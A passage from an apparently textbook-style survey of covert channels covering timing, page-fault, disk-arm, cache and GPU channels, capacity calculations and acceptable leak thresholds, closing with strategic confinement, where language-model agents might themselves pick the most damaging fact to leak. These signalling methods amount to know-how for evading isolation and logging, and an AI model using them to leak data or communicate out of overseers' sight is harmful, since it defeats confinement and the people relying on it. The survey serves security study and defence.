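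The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes a fault in how the kernel handled a register called PAR_EL1 on Arm processors in hypervisor mode, which lets seL4 host other operating systems. With the right timing, one thread (a running sequence of instructions) could overwrite the value that another was about to read back. The fault affected verified configurations too, because the proofs assume that the code for switching between threads is correct. The release notes rate the fault as a medium-severity threat to data integrity, but a register that one thread can write and another can read could also serve as a storage channel.

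A month later Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by the leaders of the seL4 verification work, announced that it had completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors. Barry (2026), who works there, says the proof needed new techniques for registers whose contents may persist when the kernel switches between programs. The seL4 Foundation has also audited the code in verified configurations that the proofs don't cover. Its *seL4 News* credits the AI company Anthropic with reporting several of the issues fixed in version 17.0.0.

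The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* acknowledges that the model does not capture every channel, and timing is the main omission. The 2013 model represents time only coarsely, as timer ticks. Murray and colleagues knew that a program could delay the next partition by calling the kernel just before its own time slot ended. Their theorem does not rule out signalling through that delay. Preventing it requires separate defences, such as the time protection that researchers have since developed for seL4.

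## Timing channels: signalling through delay

A program can leak data without changing anything another program can read. In Lampson's sixth example, which uses system load, the receiver only has to notice the machine slowing down and speeding up. Lampson conceded that this channel might be very slow but gave no figures.

The National Computer Security Center describes timing channels as essentially memoryless. Low must measure a delay as it happens or lose the digit, whereas a full disk stays full until someone deletes a file, so Low can check it at any time before then.

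### Taking turns on the processor

An operating system gives each program a slice of processor time, and a program with nothing to do can give up the rest. Shmatikov, in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, describes how two virtual machines sharing a processor could use this to communicate. To send a 0, the sender yields the processor at once. To send a 1, it computes until its slice runs out. The receiver uses a clock to measure how long it waits for each turn.

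Suppose each slice lasts 100 milliseconds, and only WebTax and Preparer's program are running. Preparer's program waits about 100 milliseconds when WebTax sends a 1 and hardly at all when it sends a 0. The system can't reasonably forbid this, because honest programs also yield while waiting for a disk and use whole slices when they have enough work. According to the National Computer Security Center, a receiver that shares the machine only with the sender can decode every digit correctly for some slice lengths. Other programs make the channel noisy, because their turns add to the wait.

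Running the two programs on separate processors does not isolate them if both processors reach memory by the same path. Each memory access blocks the path for at least one cycle, so Preparer's program can time a fixed batch of accesses and find that it takes longer when WebTax is also using memory. Giving each processor its own cache (a small, fast store for recently used data) reduces traffic on the path, but the programs can fill their caches and keep competing for memory.

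### Lipner's virtual time

These receivers all compare their own progress with a clock. In 1975 Lipner considered preventing this by giving each program a virtual clock that depended only on the program's own activity. If the clock stopped whenever Preparer's program was not running, it could not tell a wait of 100 milliseconds from no wait at all.

Lipner was not sure that this could work, because users can also tell time outside the machine. An employee of Preparer could see from a wristwatch that a job that usually takes one minute has taken two. The National Computer Security Center later objected that many system functions need real, continuous time, so resetting the clock at every switch between programs might make the machine useless. It also objected that programs can build their own clocks, for example by having one program keep increasing a counter that another reads.

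To defeat the wristwatch, the machine would have to deliver Preparer's results at times that did not depend on WebTax. That would mean leaving the processor idle whenever WebTax gave up part of its slice, instead of starting Preparer's program early. According to Purdue University's *Information Flow, Confinement & Covert Channels*, Lipner thought designers could close storage and legitimate channels with little effect on efficiency, but that closing the covert channel seemed to impose "a direct and unreasonable performance penalty". He considered closing it very difficult at best, and quite possibly impossible on a system whose users share physical resources.

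Lipner's doubt about outside clocks is a reason to think enforcement is harder than Lampson supposed, but neither of them proved that the channel must stay open.

### A message through Multics

Around 1976 Tom Van Vleck, who was working on Multics, told Bob Mullen, a colleague at Honeywell, that timing channels were unimportant because they were slow, noisy and easily clogged. A few days later, Mullen showed him two processes in the terminal room. When someone typed a phrase into one, the other typed it out a few seconds later. Van Vleck described the demonstration in a 1990 conference poster, which is now on the website Multicians.

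The processes communicated through page faults. A page fault occurs when a program needs a page of data that is not in main memory. The system then has to fetch the page from disk, which takes much longer than reading memory. Mullen's sender either read certain pages of a public library file or left them alone. His receiver then read the same pages and timed each read. A quick read meant that the page was already in memory, presumably because the sender had just used it.

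The channel worked at about the speed of a teletype on a large MIT installation under average load. Mullen's code was primitive, and when the processes lost synchronization, the receiver typed an X instead of a letter. He pointed out that better codes could handle the noise, as Shannon had shown, and that other shared resources, such as processor time and the disk cache, could carry signals at similar rates.

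Van Vleck wrote this account some fourteen years later, and he and Mullen never calculated the channel's rate. Even so, the demonstration shows that the receiver could read the signal despite ordinary noise on a busy system. In 1984 Loepere still described the page-fault channel as very noisy, but usable at a low rate if the machine was lightly loaded and the sender used an elaborate code. The two accounts probably differ because the receivers measured different things. Loepere's receiver looks for changes in how long page faults take in general, which every process on the machine affects. Mullen's tested particular pages, so other users' page faults would have interfered much less. Loepere also saw no way to detect the channel from the system's logs, since page faults happen constantly in normal use.

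Van Vleck concluded that any dynamically shared resource is a channel. A process whose waits depend on what another process has done can learn something by observing those waits. A scheduler could close the processor channel by reserving time for High and leaving it unused when High was idle, but the programs would then no longer be sharing that time dynamically.

He also argued that forbidding High programs from writing to Low files was inconsistent if timing channels stayed open. In his view, the rule existed mainly to stop Trojans, and a Trojan could signal through page faults instead. He suggested inspecting programs and allowing only approved ones to run on secret data. This would protect Bob if the inspectors were good enough, but it gives up Lampson's aim of confining arbitrary programs.

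### The disk arm

Some channels that seem to depend on timing work without a clock. Disks of the time had an arm that moved across concentric rings called cylinders. To reduce movement, many systems served requests as a lift serves floors, continuing in one direction until no requests remained ahead, then turning back. Millen credits Marvin Schaefer with discovering that the arm could carry a signal.

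In Shmatikov's example, Preparer's program reads data on cylinder 150, which leaves the disk arm there. WebTax then reads cylinder 140 to send a 1 or cylinder 160 to send a 0. Preparer's program next requests cylinders 139 and 161 together. If the arm has moved down to 140, it continues to 139 first, and if it has moved up to 160, it continues to 161 first. Preparer's program can therefore work out which digit WebTax sent from the order in which the data arrives.

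Because the receiver uses no clock, the usual definitions make this a storage channel, with the position of the arm as the shared state. But according to UC Davis course notes, the receiver could time its requests instead. Starting from cylinder 140, the arm reaches 139 sooner than it reaches 161, so a short delay for cylinder 139 also indicates a 1. This looks like a timing channel, although neither the disk nor WebTax behaves differently. The National Computer Security Center lists the disk arm among its examples of timing channels, yet one of the papers it cites for such examples is titled *Storage Channels in Disk Arm Optimization*.

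John Wray of Digital Equipment Corporation, who co-wrote that paper, questioned the division between storage and timing channels. In *An analysis of covert timing channels*, Wray (1991) argued that some channels have aspects of both and do not clearly belong to either category. Millen recalls, half-jokingly, that Wray called the disk arm a timing channel with a storage exploitation, or perhaps a storage channel with a timing exploitation. On this view, "storage" and "timing" describe ways of exploiting a channel, and the same channel may allow both.

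The National Computer Security Center agreed that there is no fundamental distinction in theory between storage and timing channels, and kept the two terms only for consistency with the Orange Book. It noted that one can turn a storage channel into a timing channel by replacing its synchronization signals with a clock. In Lampson's three-file protocol, for example, if WebTax and Preparer's program agreed to exchange one digit every second, they could drop the two files used for synchronization and keep only the data file.

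The distinction still matters when closing a channel, because a defence may stop one way of exploiting it but not the other. Lipner's virtual time would prevent Preparer's program from timing the disk, but the program could still detect which request finished first.

Wray also described a method for constructing every channel with timing characteristics in a system. He argued that, together with Kemmerer's shared resource matrix, it could construct all of a system's channels. This would have answered Lampson's doubt that anyone could list them rigorously. But in 1993 the National Computer Security Center, which knew of Wray's paper, wrote that no accepted method existed for finding all timing channels. It thought the matrix was no better for this than examining each system call by hand, and the automated tools could not help because the specifications they analysed left out timing.

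### What a cache reveals

Modern processors have a channel that resembles Mullen's on a much smaller scale. Main memory is slow compared with the processor, so the processor keeps copies of recently used data in its cache. The cache is divided into many small groups of slots called sets, and data from a given memory address can go into only one set. When a set is full, new data displaces something already there.

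A program cannot read another program's data out of the cache, but it can time access to its own data. Fast access means the data is still in the cache, while slow access means something has probably displaced it. The access time therefore carries information about what other programs have been doing.

Oh and Sasaki (2026), in *Exploiting Decompression Latency for Covert Channels in Inter-Line-Compressed LLCs*, describe Prime+Probe, a standard way of signalling like this. The receiver first fills a cache set with its own data. The sender then loads other data into the same set to send a 1, or does nothing to send a 0. When the receiver reads its data again, a delay indicates a 1. Unlike Mullen's two processes, which had to read the same file, these programs need not share any data, because they compete for the same space. The method also illustrates Wray's point, since the signal is stored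 in the cache but the receiver needs a clock to read it.

### Measurements from 2026

Oh and Sasaki studied a proposed design called the XOR cache, which makes room for more data by combining two blocks into one. The processor can recover either block from the combination if it has the other, but it may have to fetch the other from a different core's private cache, which takes extra time. In their channel, the sender sends a 1 by changing one block of a pair, which forces the cache to store the receiver's block separately. If the sender does nothing, the pair stays combined and the receiver's next access is slower.

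The typical difference was only 17 processor cycles, or about 6 nanoseconds. But the channel carried 2.9 megabits per second with just under 1% of the digits wrong, compared with 0.22 megabits per second for Prime+Probe at a similar error rate. It was faster mainly because it sent four digits per round and needed far fewer cache accesses per digit. Both figures come from a simulation of a two-core machine, so they only show what this design might leak if someone built it.

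Han and Talbot (2026), in *Dissecting the GPU Load/Store Unit and Exposing Its Security Risks*, made their measurements on real NVIDIA graphics processors (GPUs) from three generations. A GPU contains many units called multiprocessors. When a program on a multiprocessor reads from memory, the hardware first checks whether the data is in the local cache. It does this for only one read instruction at a time, so a program whose reads need long checks delays other programs on the same multiprocessor. Han and Talbot's sender caused such delays to send a 1 and did nothing to send a 0.

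The sender and receiver ran simultaneously as separate processes under NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service, which lets several processes share a GPU. Han and Talbot placed one sender and one receiver on every multiprocessor and added up the rates. They tested a second channel, based on competition for access to the cache's memory banks. The table gives their highest total rates with fewer than 1% of digits wrong. The figures in brackets are the averages per multiprocessor.

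| GPU | Multiprocessors | Cache-lookup channel, Mb/s | Memory-bank channel, Mb/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 80 | 20.0 (0.25 each) | 11.4 (0.14 each) |
| A100 (2020) | 108 | 27.0 (0.25 each) | 18.0 (0.17 each) |
| H100 (2022) | 132 | 44.0 (0.33 each) | 29.3 (0.22 each) |

Han and Talbot attribute the increase to having more multiprocessors and to the shorter time each one takes per digit. For the lookup channel, the increase from the V100 to the A100 came entirely from the added multiprocessors, since the rate per multiprocessor stayed at 0.25 megabits per second. From the A100 to the H100, both factors contributed.

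The comparison is fair because the same researchers ran the same protocol on all three chips. It shows that two programs placed this way can communicate faster on the newer chips. But it covers only three chips from one manufacturer, the latest from 2022, and two channels in one part of each chip, so it does not show that leaks in general are growing or that faster hardware has to leak more. NVIDIA also offers a mode that gives each customer separate multiprocessors, which would remove the sharing these two channels depend on. The figures are not upper limits, because a better protocol might carry more.

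An honest program can leak through the same delays. Han and Talbot timed a GPU as it encrypted data with AES, a standard cipher. The program looked up values in a table at positions that depended on the secret key, so the time taken also depended on the key. On the H100, they recovered a full 128-bit key from memory-bank delays after 25 million samples. They took the timings directly from the GPU program, without the noise that an outside attacker would face.

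The 2.9 megabits per second for compressed caches is for a single pair of programs on a simulated machine, while the 44 for GPUs is the total for 132 pairs on a real one, so the figures don't show that GPUs leak fifteen times as much. Fayolle, De Almeida Braga and Geimer (2026), in *Practice Makes (Im)Perfect*, reviewed 83 papers on attacks of this kind and found an average of almost six flaws in each paper's evaluation of its results. They call comparisons of raw rates from different set-ups "at best meaningless". Even error rates may not be comparable, because some researchers count only flipped digits while others also count missing and extra ones.

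However, differences in set-up are too small to explain the gap between these rates and those of the 1970s. Loepere put the speed of an old teletype at about 100 bits per second. At that rate, a million-bit file of tax records would take nearly three hours to send through a channel like Mullen's. A single multiprocessor on the H100 could send it in about three seconds, not counting error correction.

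## Calculating how much a covert channel can carry

The upper limit on how much a covert channel can carry is its capacity, which researchers' measurements on caches and graphics processors do not give. To calculate capacity for a computer, one first has to decide what counts as the channel's input, output and noise. *Covert Channel Capacity* (Millen, 1987) showed how to do this with very little mathematics.

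### The computer as a channel

Millen's computer has a state, which can change whenever a user enters an input. It might seem natural to treat each of High's inputs as one use of the channel. But High could enter a hundred inputs between two of Low's observations, or none at all. Millen therefore divides time into trials, each of which ends when Low receives an output. In each trial:

- X is the sequence of inputs that High enters, which may be empty.
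- V is the sequence of inputs from everyone else, including Low.
- Y is the output that Low receives.

X is the channel's input and Y is its output. V is the noise, although Low knows at least the part it entered itself. In the disk-quota example, X is whether WebTax takes the last free block, and Y is whether the system grants Low's request for one. If another user has already taken the block, the system refuses Low's request whatever WebTax does.

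### Why noninterference gives zero capacity

Noninterference means that deleting High's inputs never changes what Low observes. Millen proved that if High does not interfere with Low, and X is independent of V, then I(X;Y) = 0. The proof has three steps:

1. Once High's inputs are deleted, only V remains. Since the deletion does not change Low's output, V alone determines Y.
2. X is independent of V, so knowing X does not change the probability of any value of V. It therefore does not change the probability of any value of Y either.
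3. X and Y are therefore independent, and the mutual information of independent variables is zero.

In symbols, with each sum taken over every v that produces the output y:

P(X = x and Y = y) = Σ P(X = x and V = v) = Σ P(X = x) P(V = v) = P(X = x) P(Y = y)

The first equality uses noninterference and the second uses independence. The argument works for any distribution of X, so the capacity is also zero.

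The theorem needs the independence condition because information can reach Low without passing through the covert channel. Suppose Bob gives his income to WebTax and also types it into a public survey on the same machine. V and X then both contain his income, and Preparer can learn it even if WebTax leaks nothing. Millen excludes such correlations because they obscure how much the machine itself contributes to the flow of information.

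### The flip machine

The converse of the theorem is false, because a machine can fail the noninterference test and still transmit nothing. Millen showed this with a two-state machine adapted from an example by David Sutherland. The machine starts in state 0. High, Low and a third user each have a single command, which flips the state. Low can also read the state, which is 0 after an even number of flips and 1 after an odd number.

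High can flip once to send a 1 or do nothing to send a 0. If the other users make an even number of flips in total, Low reads the correct digit. If they make an odd number, Low reads the wrong one. Let q be the probability that the number is even. High does best by sending 0 and 1 equally often, and the capacity is

C = 1 − H(q), where H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂ (1 − q)

| q | H(q) | Capacity, bits per trial |
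|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| 0.6 | 0.971 | 0.029 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

When q is 1, Low always reads the correct digit. The second row describes the channel from MacKay's textbook that gets one digit in ten wrong. When q is 0.6, Low still reads the correct digit 60% of the time, but High needs about 34 trials for each digit of a long message. When q is 0.5, Low does no better than guessing at random.

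The machine still fails the noninterference test when q is 0.5. If High flips once and nobody else does anything, Low reads 1, but if we delete High's flip, Low reads 0. One such sequence is enough to fail the test, whereas mutual information depends on how likely each sequence is.

The channel carries nothing in this case only because Low doesn't know what the third user did. The third user's flips hide High's digit as a random secret key would. If Preparer controls or can watch the third user's program, Preparer can correct for the flips and recover the full bit. Millen calls noninterference "pessimistic" because it implicitly assumes that an attacker may know or control everyone else's inputs.

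Under that assumption, a system that fails the test does leak. Deleting High's inputs from some input sequence must change Low's output. If the other users enter their part of that sequence, High can send one bit by either entering its own part or staying silent.

Sutherland's definition can err in the other direction. Under it, information flows only if Low's observation rules out some of High's possible inputs. If Low sees only the state of the flip machine, a reading of 1 rules out none of High's inputs, because the other users may have made an odd or an even number of flips. This is true even when q is 0.9 and the channel carries half a bit per trial.

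None of these tests measures how quickly information escapes. For deterministic machines with a finite number of states, *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) proves that the amount of information High can convey grows either linearly or logarithmically with time. In the logarithmic case, the capacity is zero, although some information still escapes.

Converting bits per trial into bits per second requires knowing how often Low reads the flip machine. If Low reads it once a day, Low learns at most one bit a day. If Low reads it thousands of times a second, High may not have time to enter anything in most trials.

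### When the signals are delays

In a timing channel, the length of a trial is the signal. Moskowitz, Greenwald and Kang (1996), in *An Analysis of the Timed Z-channel*, analyse a version of the shared-processor channel in which every job lasts one tick. WebTax signals a 0 by submitting nothing, so that Preparer's job finishes in one tick, and a 1 by submitting a job, so that Preparer's job finishes in two.

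Without noise, each symbol carries H(X) bits on average and takes an average of E(T) ticks. Over a long message, the rate is H(X)/E(T), so the capacity is

C = max H(X)/E(T)

where the maximum is over every possible mix of short and long delays. If there is noise, I(X;Y) replaces H(X).

Moskowitz and Kang warn that maximising the top and bottom of the fraction separately gives the wrong answer. Here H(X) is at most 1 bit and E(T) is at most 2 ticks, which would suggest a capacity of 0.5 bits per tick. But WebTax can beat that just by using the two delays equally often:

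| Share of short delays | H(X) | E(T), ticks | Bits per tick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.881 | 1.700 | 0.518 |
| 50% | 1.000 | 1.500 | 0.667 |
| 61.8% | 0.959 | 1.382 | 0.694 |
| 80% | 0.722 | 1.200 | 0.602 |

WebTax does best by using short delays somewhat more often, because the time it saves outweighs the loss of entropy. In the best mix, both symbols carry the same number of bits per tick. If one carried more, WebTax could gain by using it more often. The long delay lasts twice as long, so it must carry twice as many bits. A symbol with probability P carries −log₂ P bits, so if a is the share of short delays, this requires

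1 − a = a²

The solution is a ≈ 0.618, or 1/φ, where φ = (1 + √5)/2 ≈ 1.618 is the golden ratio. Each tick then carries log₂ φ, or about 0.694 bits.

Shannon's method of counting messages gives the same answer. A message that lasts n ticks ends in either a short delay, preceded by n − 1 ticks of earlier symbols, or a long delay, preceded by n − 2 ticks. The number of possible messages is therefore the sum of the numbers for the two previous lengths, which produces the Fibonacci sequence 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, .... For long messages, each extra tick multiplies the number of possible messages by about φ, which adds log₂ φ bits.

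If a tick is 10 milliseconds, the channel carries about 69 bits per second, so WebTax could send a million-bit file of tax records in about four hours.

On a real system, the time needed to send a symbol may also depend on the symbol before it. The National Computer Security Center worked through an example from Secure Xenix, a version of Unix. The sender signals a 1 by leaving the system's table of open files full, and a 0 by leaving room in it. Sending a 1 takes 18 milliseconds if the table is already full, but 30 if the sender has to fill it first. Sending a 0 takes about 18 milliseconds in either case. Millen later extended Shannon's counting to such cases, and his method gives this channel a capacity of 47.63 bits per second.

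A simpler method, which averages the four durations, gives 47.28. The results are close because most of the durations are similar. For a second, much slower channel, the Center reports 0.512 bits per second by Millen's method and 0.572 by the simpler one. These figures can't both be right, because Millen's method gives the maximum rate, and the simpler method gives the rate for equal numbers of 0s and 1s, which can't exceed the maximum.

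### The timed Z-channel

Moskowitz and colleagues then added noise to the processor example by including an honest program on High's side that also submits jobs. When WebTax stays idle to send a 0, the honest program may submit a job, in which case Preparer's job takes two ticks and Preparer's program records a 1. When WebTax sends a 1, Preparer's job takes two ticks anyway, so a 1 always arrives correctly. This is called a timed Z-channel because lines drawn from each input to its possible outputs form a Z, and the two outputs take different amounts of time.

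Let r be the probability that the honest program submits a job when WebTax is idle. Moskowitz and colleagues proved that one can find the capacity by solving an equation, without having to search for the best mix of symbols. For delays of one and two ticks, the capacity is log₂ w, where w is the positive solution of

K/w + 1/w² = 1, with K = (1 − r) × r^(r/(1 − r))

Without noise, K is 1 and w is the golden ratio. Other values of r give:

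| Chance of turning a 0 into a 1 | Bits per tick | Bits per second with 10 ms ticks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.694 | 69 |
| 10% | 0.493 | 49 |
| 50% | 0.180 | 18 |
| 90% | 0.028 | 2.8 |

The channel can still carry information when the honest program spoils nine 0s in ten. The tenth produces a one-tick delay, which can happen only if WebTax sent a 0, so a suitable code can still get the message through. The capacity falls to zero only when the honest program submits a job every time. Moskowitz and colleagues also found that the sender should keep using 0s even when they are very unreliable. As r approaches 100%, the best share of 0s approaches 1/e, or about 37%.

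The same calculation applies to a network the paper describes, in which three computers pass a token around a ring and only the holder may transmit. The Low computer times how long the token takes to return, which is three steps if nobody transmits and six if the middle-level computer sends a message to the High one. The middle-level computer can therefore signal to Low by sending or withholding messages, and its genuine messages are the noise. If three steps count as one tick, the two times are one tick and two ticks, so the capacities are those in the table.

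### Trading errors for speed

A sender can often transmit faster by accepting more errors. In *Understanding and Mitigating Covert and Side Channel Vulnerabilities Introduced by RowHammer Defenses*, Bostancı, Canpolat and colleagues (2025) simulated a channel in which doing so first increased and then reduced the amount of information carried. Programs can corrupt data in some memory chips by accessing neighbouring rows very rapidly, a fault called RowHammer. Newer chips can count the accesses and refresh the rows at risk, but this briefly blocks other programs from using the memory, so the sender triggers a refresh to send a 1.

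Bostancı and colleagues calculated capacity as the raw rate multiplied by 1 − H(e), where e is the error rate. This is the flip machine's formula, applied to each digit sent. They also tried three and four different signals, which the receiver distinguished by how soon the refresh came:

| Signals | Raw rate, kb/s | Error rate | Capacity, kb/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38.6 | about 0% | 38.6 |
| 3 | 61.7 | 4% | 46.7 |
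| 4 | 76.8 | 29% | 10.1 |

With three signals, the extra speed more than made up for the errors. With four, the raw rate was even higher, but most of the capacity was lost. In a separate test with two signals, another program accessed the same part of memory at the same time. The capacity fell to 27.8 kilobits per second at an error rate of 5%, and stayed above 20.9 until the interference was extremely heavy.

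*A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) reports a much slower channel between two graphics processors that share a computer's main memory. At 50 bits per second, 0.5% of the bits were wrong, and at 100 bits per second, about 9% were. By the same formula, the faster setting can carry more information despite its errors, about 56 bits per second compared with 48, but the sender would need a good error-correcting code to benefit.

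The formula assumes that 0s and 1s are equally likely to go wrong. Suppose instead that a tenth of the 0s turn into 1s but no 1s turn into 0s, as in a Z-channel with equal-length symbols, and that the overall error rate is 5%. The capacity is then 0.76 bits per digit, while the formula gives 0.71. The formula also doesn't account for missing and extra digits, which Fayolle and colleagues noted are included in some published error rates.

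### What the estimates assume

The flip machine's capacity can be anything from zero to one bit per trial, depending on what the other users do. The National Computer Security Center reports that other programs can reduce a real channel's rate by up to about 75%, though not on every machine or at all times. It therefore tells analysts to assume that only the sender and receiver are running, that there is no noise and that synchronization takes no time. This is sensible because a Trojan could wait until the machine is quiet. Millen suggested a less strict approach, in which analysts treat inputs an attacker might control as part of the attack and model the rest as a random load.

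The simple formulas assume that each use of the channel is independent of the others. That assumption fails when the machine's output depends on earlier inputs, or when the sender adjusts to what the receiver has already seen. For such systems, *Quantitative Analysis of Information Leakage in Probabilistic and Nondeterministic Systems* (2011) proposes using directed information, which measures how much each output reveals about the inputs so far, given the earlier outputs.

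Measuring a channel doesn't avoid these difficulties, and random variation makes it hard to recognise a capacity of zero. In a finite set of measurements, inputs and outputs nearly always look slightly related, even if there is no channel. *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning* (2022) therefore simulates the amount of mutual information that noise alone would produce. A result above that level indicates a channel, while a lower one is consistent with no channel but doesn't prove that there is none.

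The estimate also depends on finding the fastest way to use a channel. The National Computer Security Center found that in most Unix systems, about ten to forty operations can change or read a typical shared variable. When analysts applied Kemmerer's matrix to the Secure Xenix manuals, they missed about half of the relevant operations for one variable. A later source code analysis found them. If one of the missed operations is the fastest, the calculated capacity is too low.

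A sender can also use several channels at once, and their rates may add up. The Orange Book did not require analysts to consider this, and any total they calculate includes only the channels they know about. Bostancı and colleagues write that nobody had analysed RowHammer defences for timing channels before, although manufacturers had already adopted several of these defences. Any earlier estimate for a computer with such a defence would have left out the defence's timing channel.

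## When a small leak is still too large

Once analysts have estimated a channel's capacity, somebody has to decide whether it is low enough to ignore. At 1 bit per second, a program would need more than eleven days to leak a million-bit file of tax records. It could leak a 50-bit password in under a minute and the answer to a yes-or-no question in a second. The protection a low capacity gives therefore depends on the length of the most harmful message.

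### The Orange Book's thresholds

The Orange Book includes a short chapter, *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, on how fast is too fast:

| Rate | Guidance | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Over 100 bits per second | Too high for a secure system | Many computer terminals ran at about this speed |
| Under 1 bit per second | Acceptable in most settings | Slowing the channel further could be very costly |
| Over 0.1 bits per second | The system should be able to record its use | Recording can reveal serious leaks without hurting performance |

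According to the guideline, nobody should call a computer secure if it can leak data as fast as a common device normally outputs it. The limit of 1 bit per second is a compromise, because some slow channels are part of a system's basic design and slowing them further often slows the system for honest users too.

These reasons concern terminals and performance, not the value of the data. The National Computer Security Center conceded in 1993 that no specific policy justified the figures of 0.1 and 1. By 1999 Millen found it hard to think of even 100 bits per second as high, because some hardware channels carried thousands and were nearly unavoidable. But he also thought 1 bit per second could be too fast. Your most valuable information, he wrote, is probably your 512-bit encryption key. At that rate the key would leak in less than nine minutes, and whoever received it could read everything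 it protects.

The Center gave two examples of how much the right limit can vary. The first is a computer that processes 10,000 classified satellite images of crops, each about two million bits long. A channel of 10,000 bits per second would leak only about 18 images an hour, less than 0.2% of the collection, and anyone using it for longer would probably get caught, so the Center considered the threat negligible. The second is a computer that generates 64-bit encryption keys, each valid for an eight-hour session. A channel of 0.1 bits per second would leak a key in under 11 minutes, so the Center suggested a limit of 0.002 bits per second. The two acceptable rates differ by a factor of five million. The Center concluded that nobody could set the limits while designing or evaluating a computer, before knowing what people would use it for.

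Logging a channel's use doesn't make up for a badly chosen limit. The Orange Book required systems to be able to keep such logs, but it didn't require anyone to turn logging on. The Center also warned that legitimate work and covert signalling often use the same system calls, so someone reading the log may not be able to tell them apart. If the sender encrypts the data first, the log can't show what leaked. A leak that takes 11 minutes may also be over long before anyone reads the log.

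### Waiting for one answer

Proctor and Neumann (1992), in *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, doubted that many security officers care only about how quickly data escapes and not about whether it escapes. They describe a channel that appears to carry one bit per second but is so noisy that only a millionth of a bit per second is usable. A spy could still learn the answer to a secret yes-or-no question by waiting a million seconds, or almost twelve days.

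Their other example is a channel that delivers one digit every 1,000 seconds and gets a quarter of them wrong. The sender repeats the answer, and the spy believes whichever version arrives more often:

| Digits received | Waiting time | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 minutes | 75% |
| 3 | 50 minutes | 84% |
| 9 | 2.5 hours | 95% |
| 19 | 5.3 hours | 99% |

This channel's capacity is about 0.19 bits per digit, which suggests that one bit would take an hour and a half to leak. Only a long message can approach that rate, so the capacity overstates the speed of this leak. But five hours is still a short time to keep an important secret.

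Proctor and Neumann accepted slow channels in a few situations. Some military data needs to stay secret only briefly, so a leak may do no harm if the data arrives after that. When people can put a price on the data, exploiting a slow channel may cost more than the data is worth. Preparer wouldn't spend three months extracting an income figure that it could sell for $20. But Proctor and Neumann thought it foolish, and perhaps illegal, to price data that protects national security. They wanted most installations to have no covert channels at all, and they proposed designs intended to achieve this.

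### Four bits through a channel with zero capacity

Capacity can also make a leak look slower than it is. Moskowitz and Kang describe a noiseless channel that slows down with every use. The first binary digit takes 1 tick, the second takes 2, the third takes 4, and the nth takes 2ⁿ⁻¹. The total time for n digits is

1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 2ⁿ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ − 1 ticks

so the average rate is n/(2ⁿ − 1) bits per tick. The capacity is the limit of this rate as n grows, which is zero. Yet four bits arrive in 15 ticks without any errors. If a tick is 10 milliseconds, the times are:

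| Length of message | Time |
|---|---|
| 4 bits | 0.15 seconds |
| 10 bits | 10 seconds |
| 20 bits | 2.9 hours |
| 30 bits | 124 days |
| 40 bits | 348 years |

Ten bits can encode Bob's income to the nearest thousand, up to about a million, so WebTax could send it in ten seconds. The million-bit file would never arrive. A computer might behave roughly like this if it doubled its response time after every request.

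Moskowitz and Kang also mention a channel that carries 100 bits perfectly in its first tick and only noise afterwards. Its capacity is zero too, because the 100 bits make no difference to an average taken over unlimited time.

Noninterference is a stronger guarantee than zero capacity. When it holds, and High's inputs are independent of everyone else's, Low learns nothing from a message of any length. In Moskowitz and Kang's examples, Low can learn a great deal even though the long-run rate is zero. Both examples need a channel that changes over time. If a channel behaves the same way at every use, regardless of what came before, k uses can convey at most k times the capacity per use, so a capacity limit does restrict short messages.

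Moskowitz and Kang proposed a "small message criterion" to use alongside capacity. It defines the leak a system will tolerate by the message's length in bits, how long it takes to send and how accurately it arrives. Bob might decide that nobody should be able to learn one bit about him within a day with 99% accuracy. Proctor and Neumann's channel with one error in four fails this test because it can send a bit that accurately in about five hours. If Bob's secret mattered for just one hour, the channel would pass, because its accuracy would still be only about 84%. The criterion can also be stricter for more sensitive data. Moskowitz and Kang didn't recommend particular values.

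### Choosing the most damaging fact

Someone applying the criterion has to know which short messages would do harm. Schroeder de Witt asks what happens if the programs on both sides can work this out for themselves, which he calls the strategic confinement problem. He distinguishes a limit on leakage, the number of bits the service's owner can recover, from a limit on harm to the customer. A limit on leakage does not ensure a limit on harm if the sender can use the whole channel to send the most damaging fact, though designers often infer one from the other.

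Suppose the only channel out of WebTax carries 0.001 bits per second, and Bob's record is 10,000 bits long. The whole record would take 10 million seconds, or about 116 days, to leak. But if Bob has applied for a loan, the most damaging fact may be whether he is likely to default. That is one bit, which would leak in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. A random bit from his record, such as part of his house number, would take as long to leak and be almost worthless.

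If WebTax and Preparer's program can both identify this question as the most important one, WebTax can answer it without using any of the channel's capacity to specify which question it is answering. Schroeder de Witt compares such a question to a Schelling point, an option that people settle on without communicating because it stands out.

WebTax can send even fewer bits if the answer is usually no. If 5% of its customers are likely to default, each answer has an entropy of only 0.29 bits. A good code could then report on 1,000 customers in about 290 bits, which would take a little over three days.

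Schroeder de Witt gives three conditions, any one of which is enough to restore the link between leakage and harm:

- The sender is not strategic, meaning that it does not choose what to send according to the effect.
- The sender and receiver lack the shared knowledge to settle on a harmful fact.
- The remaining capacity is less than the entropy of the most harmful fact they could choose.

Reducing a channel's capacity often works when an attacker needs many bits to do harm. Someone who wanted to copy Preparer's tax methods, for example, would probably need a large part of its database. When one bit is enough to do harm, the total leak has to stay below about one bit. A channel that leaks 0.001 bits per second reaches that limit in about 17 minutes, so Bob would have to stop the program before then or close the channel.

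According to Schroeder de Witt, an ordinary program has no reason to prefer a credit score to any other fragment of the record. This is true of a program that leaks by accident, but Preparer could have written WebTax to send the credit score. Lampson wanted to confine programs written to leak, and Proctor and Neumann's spy had already picked a question. Small leaks were therefore dangerous before strategic software existed. Learned agents, such as those built on language models, add a new risk that the program might itself choose which fact to leak after reading the data, without its developer having planned a leak.

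He also acknowledges that researchers in quantitative information flow already measure leaks by their value to an attacker. In their models, the analyst specifies in advance what is valuable. He is concerned instead with agents that decide this for themselves, using shared knowledge that the analyst may not have.

### Whether this is only compression

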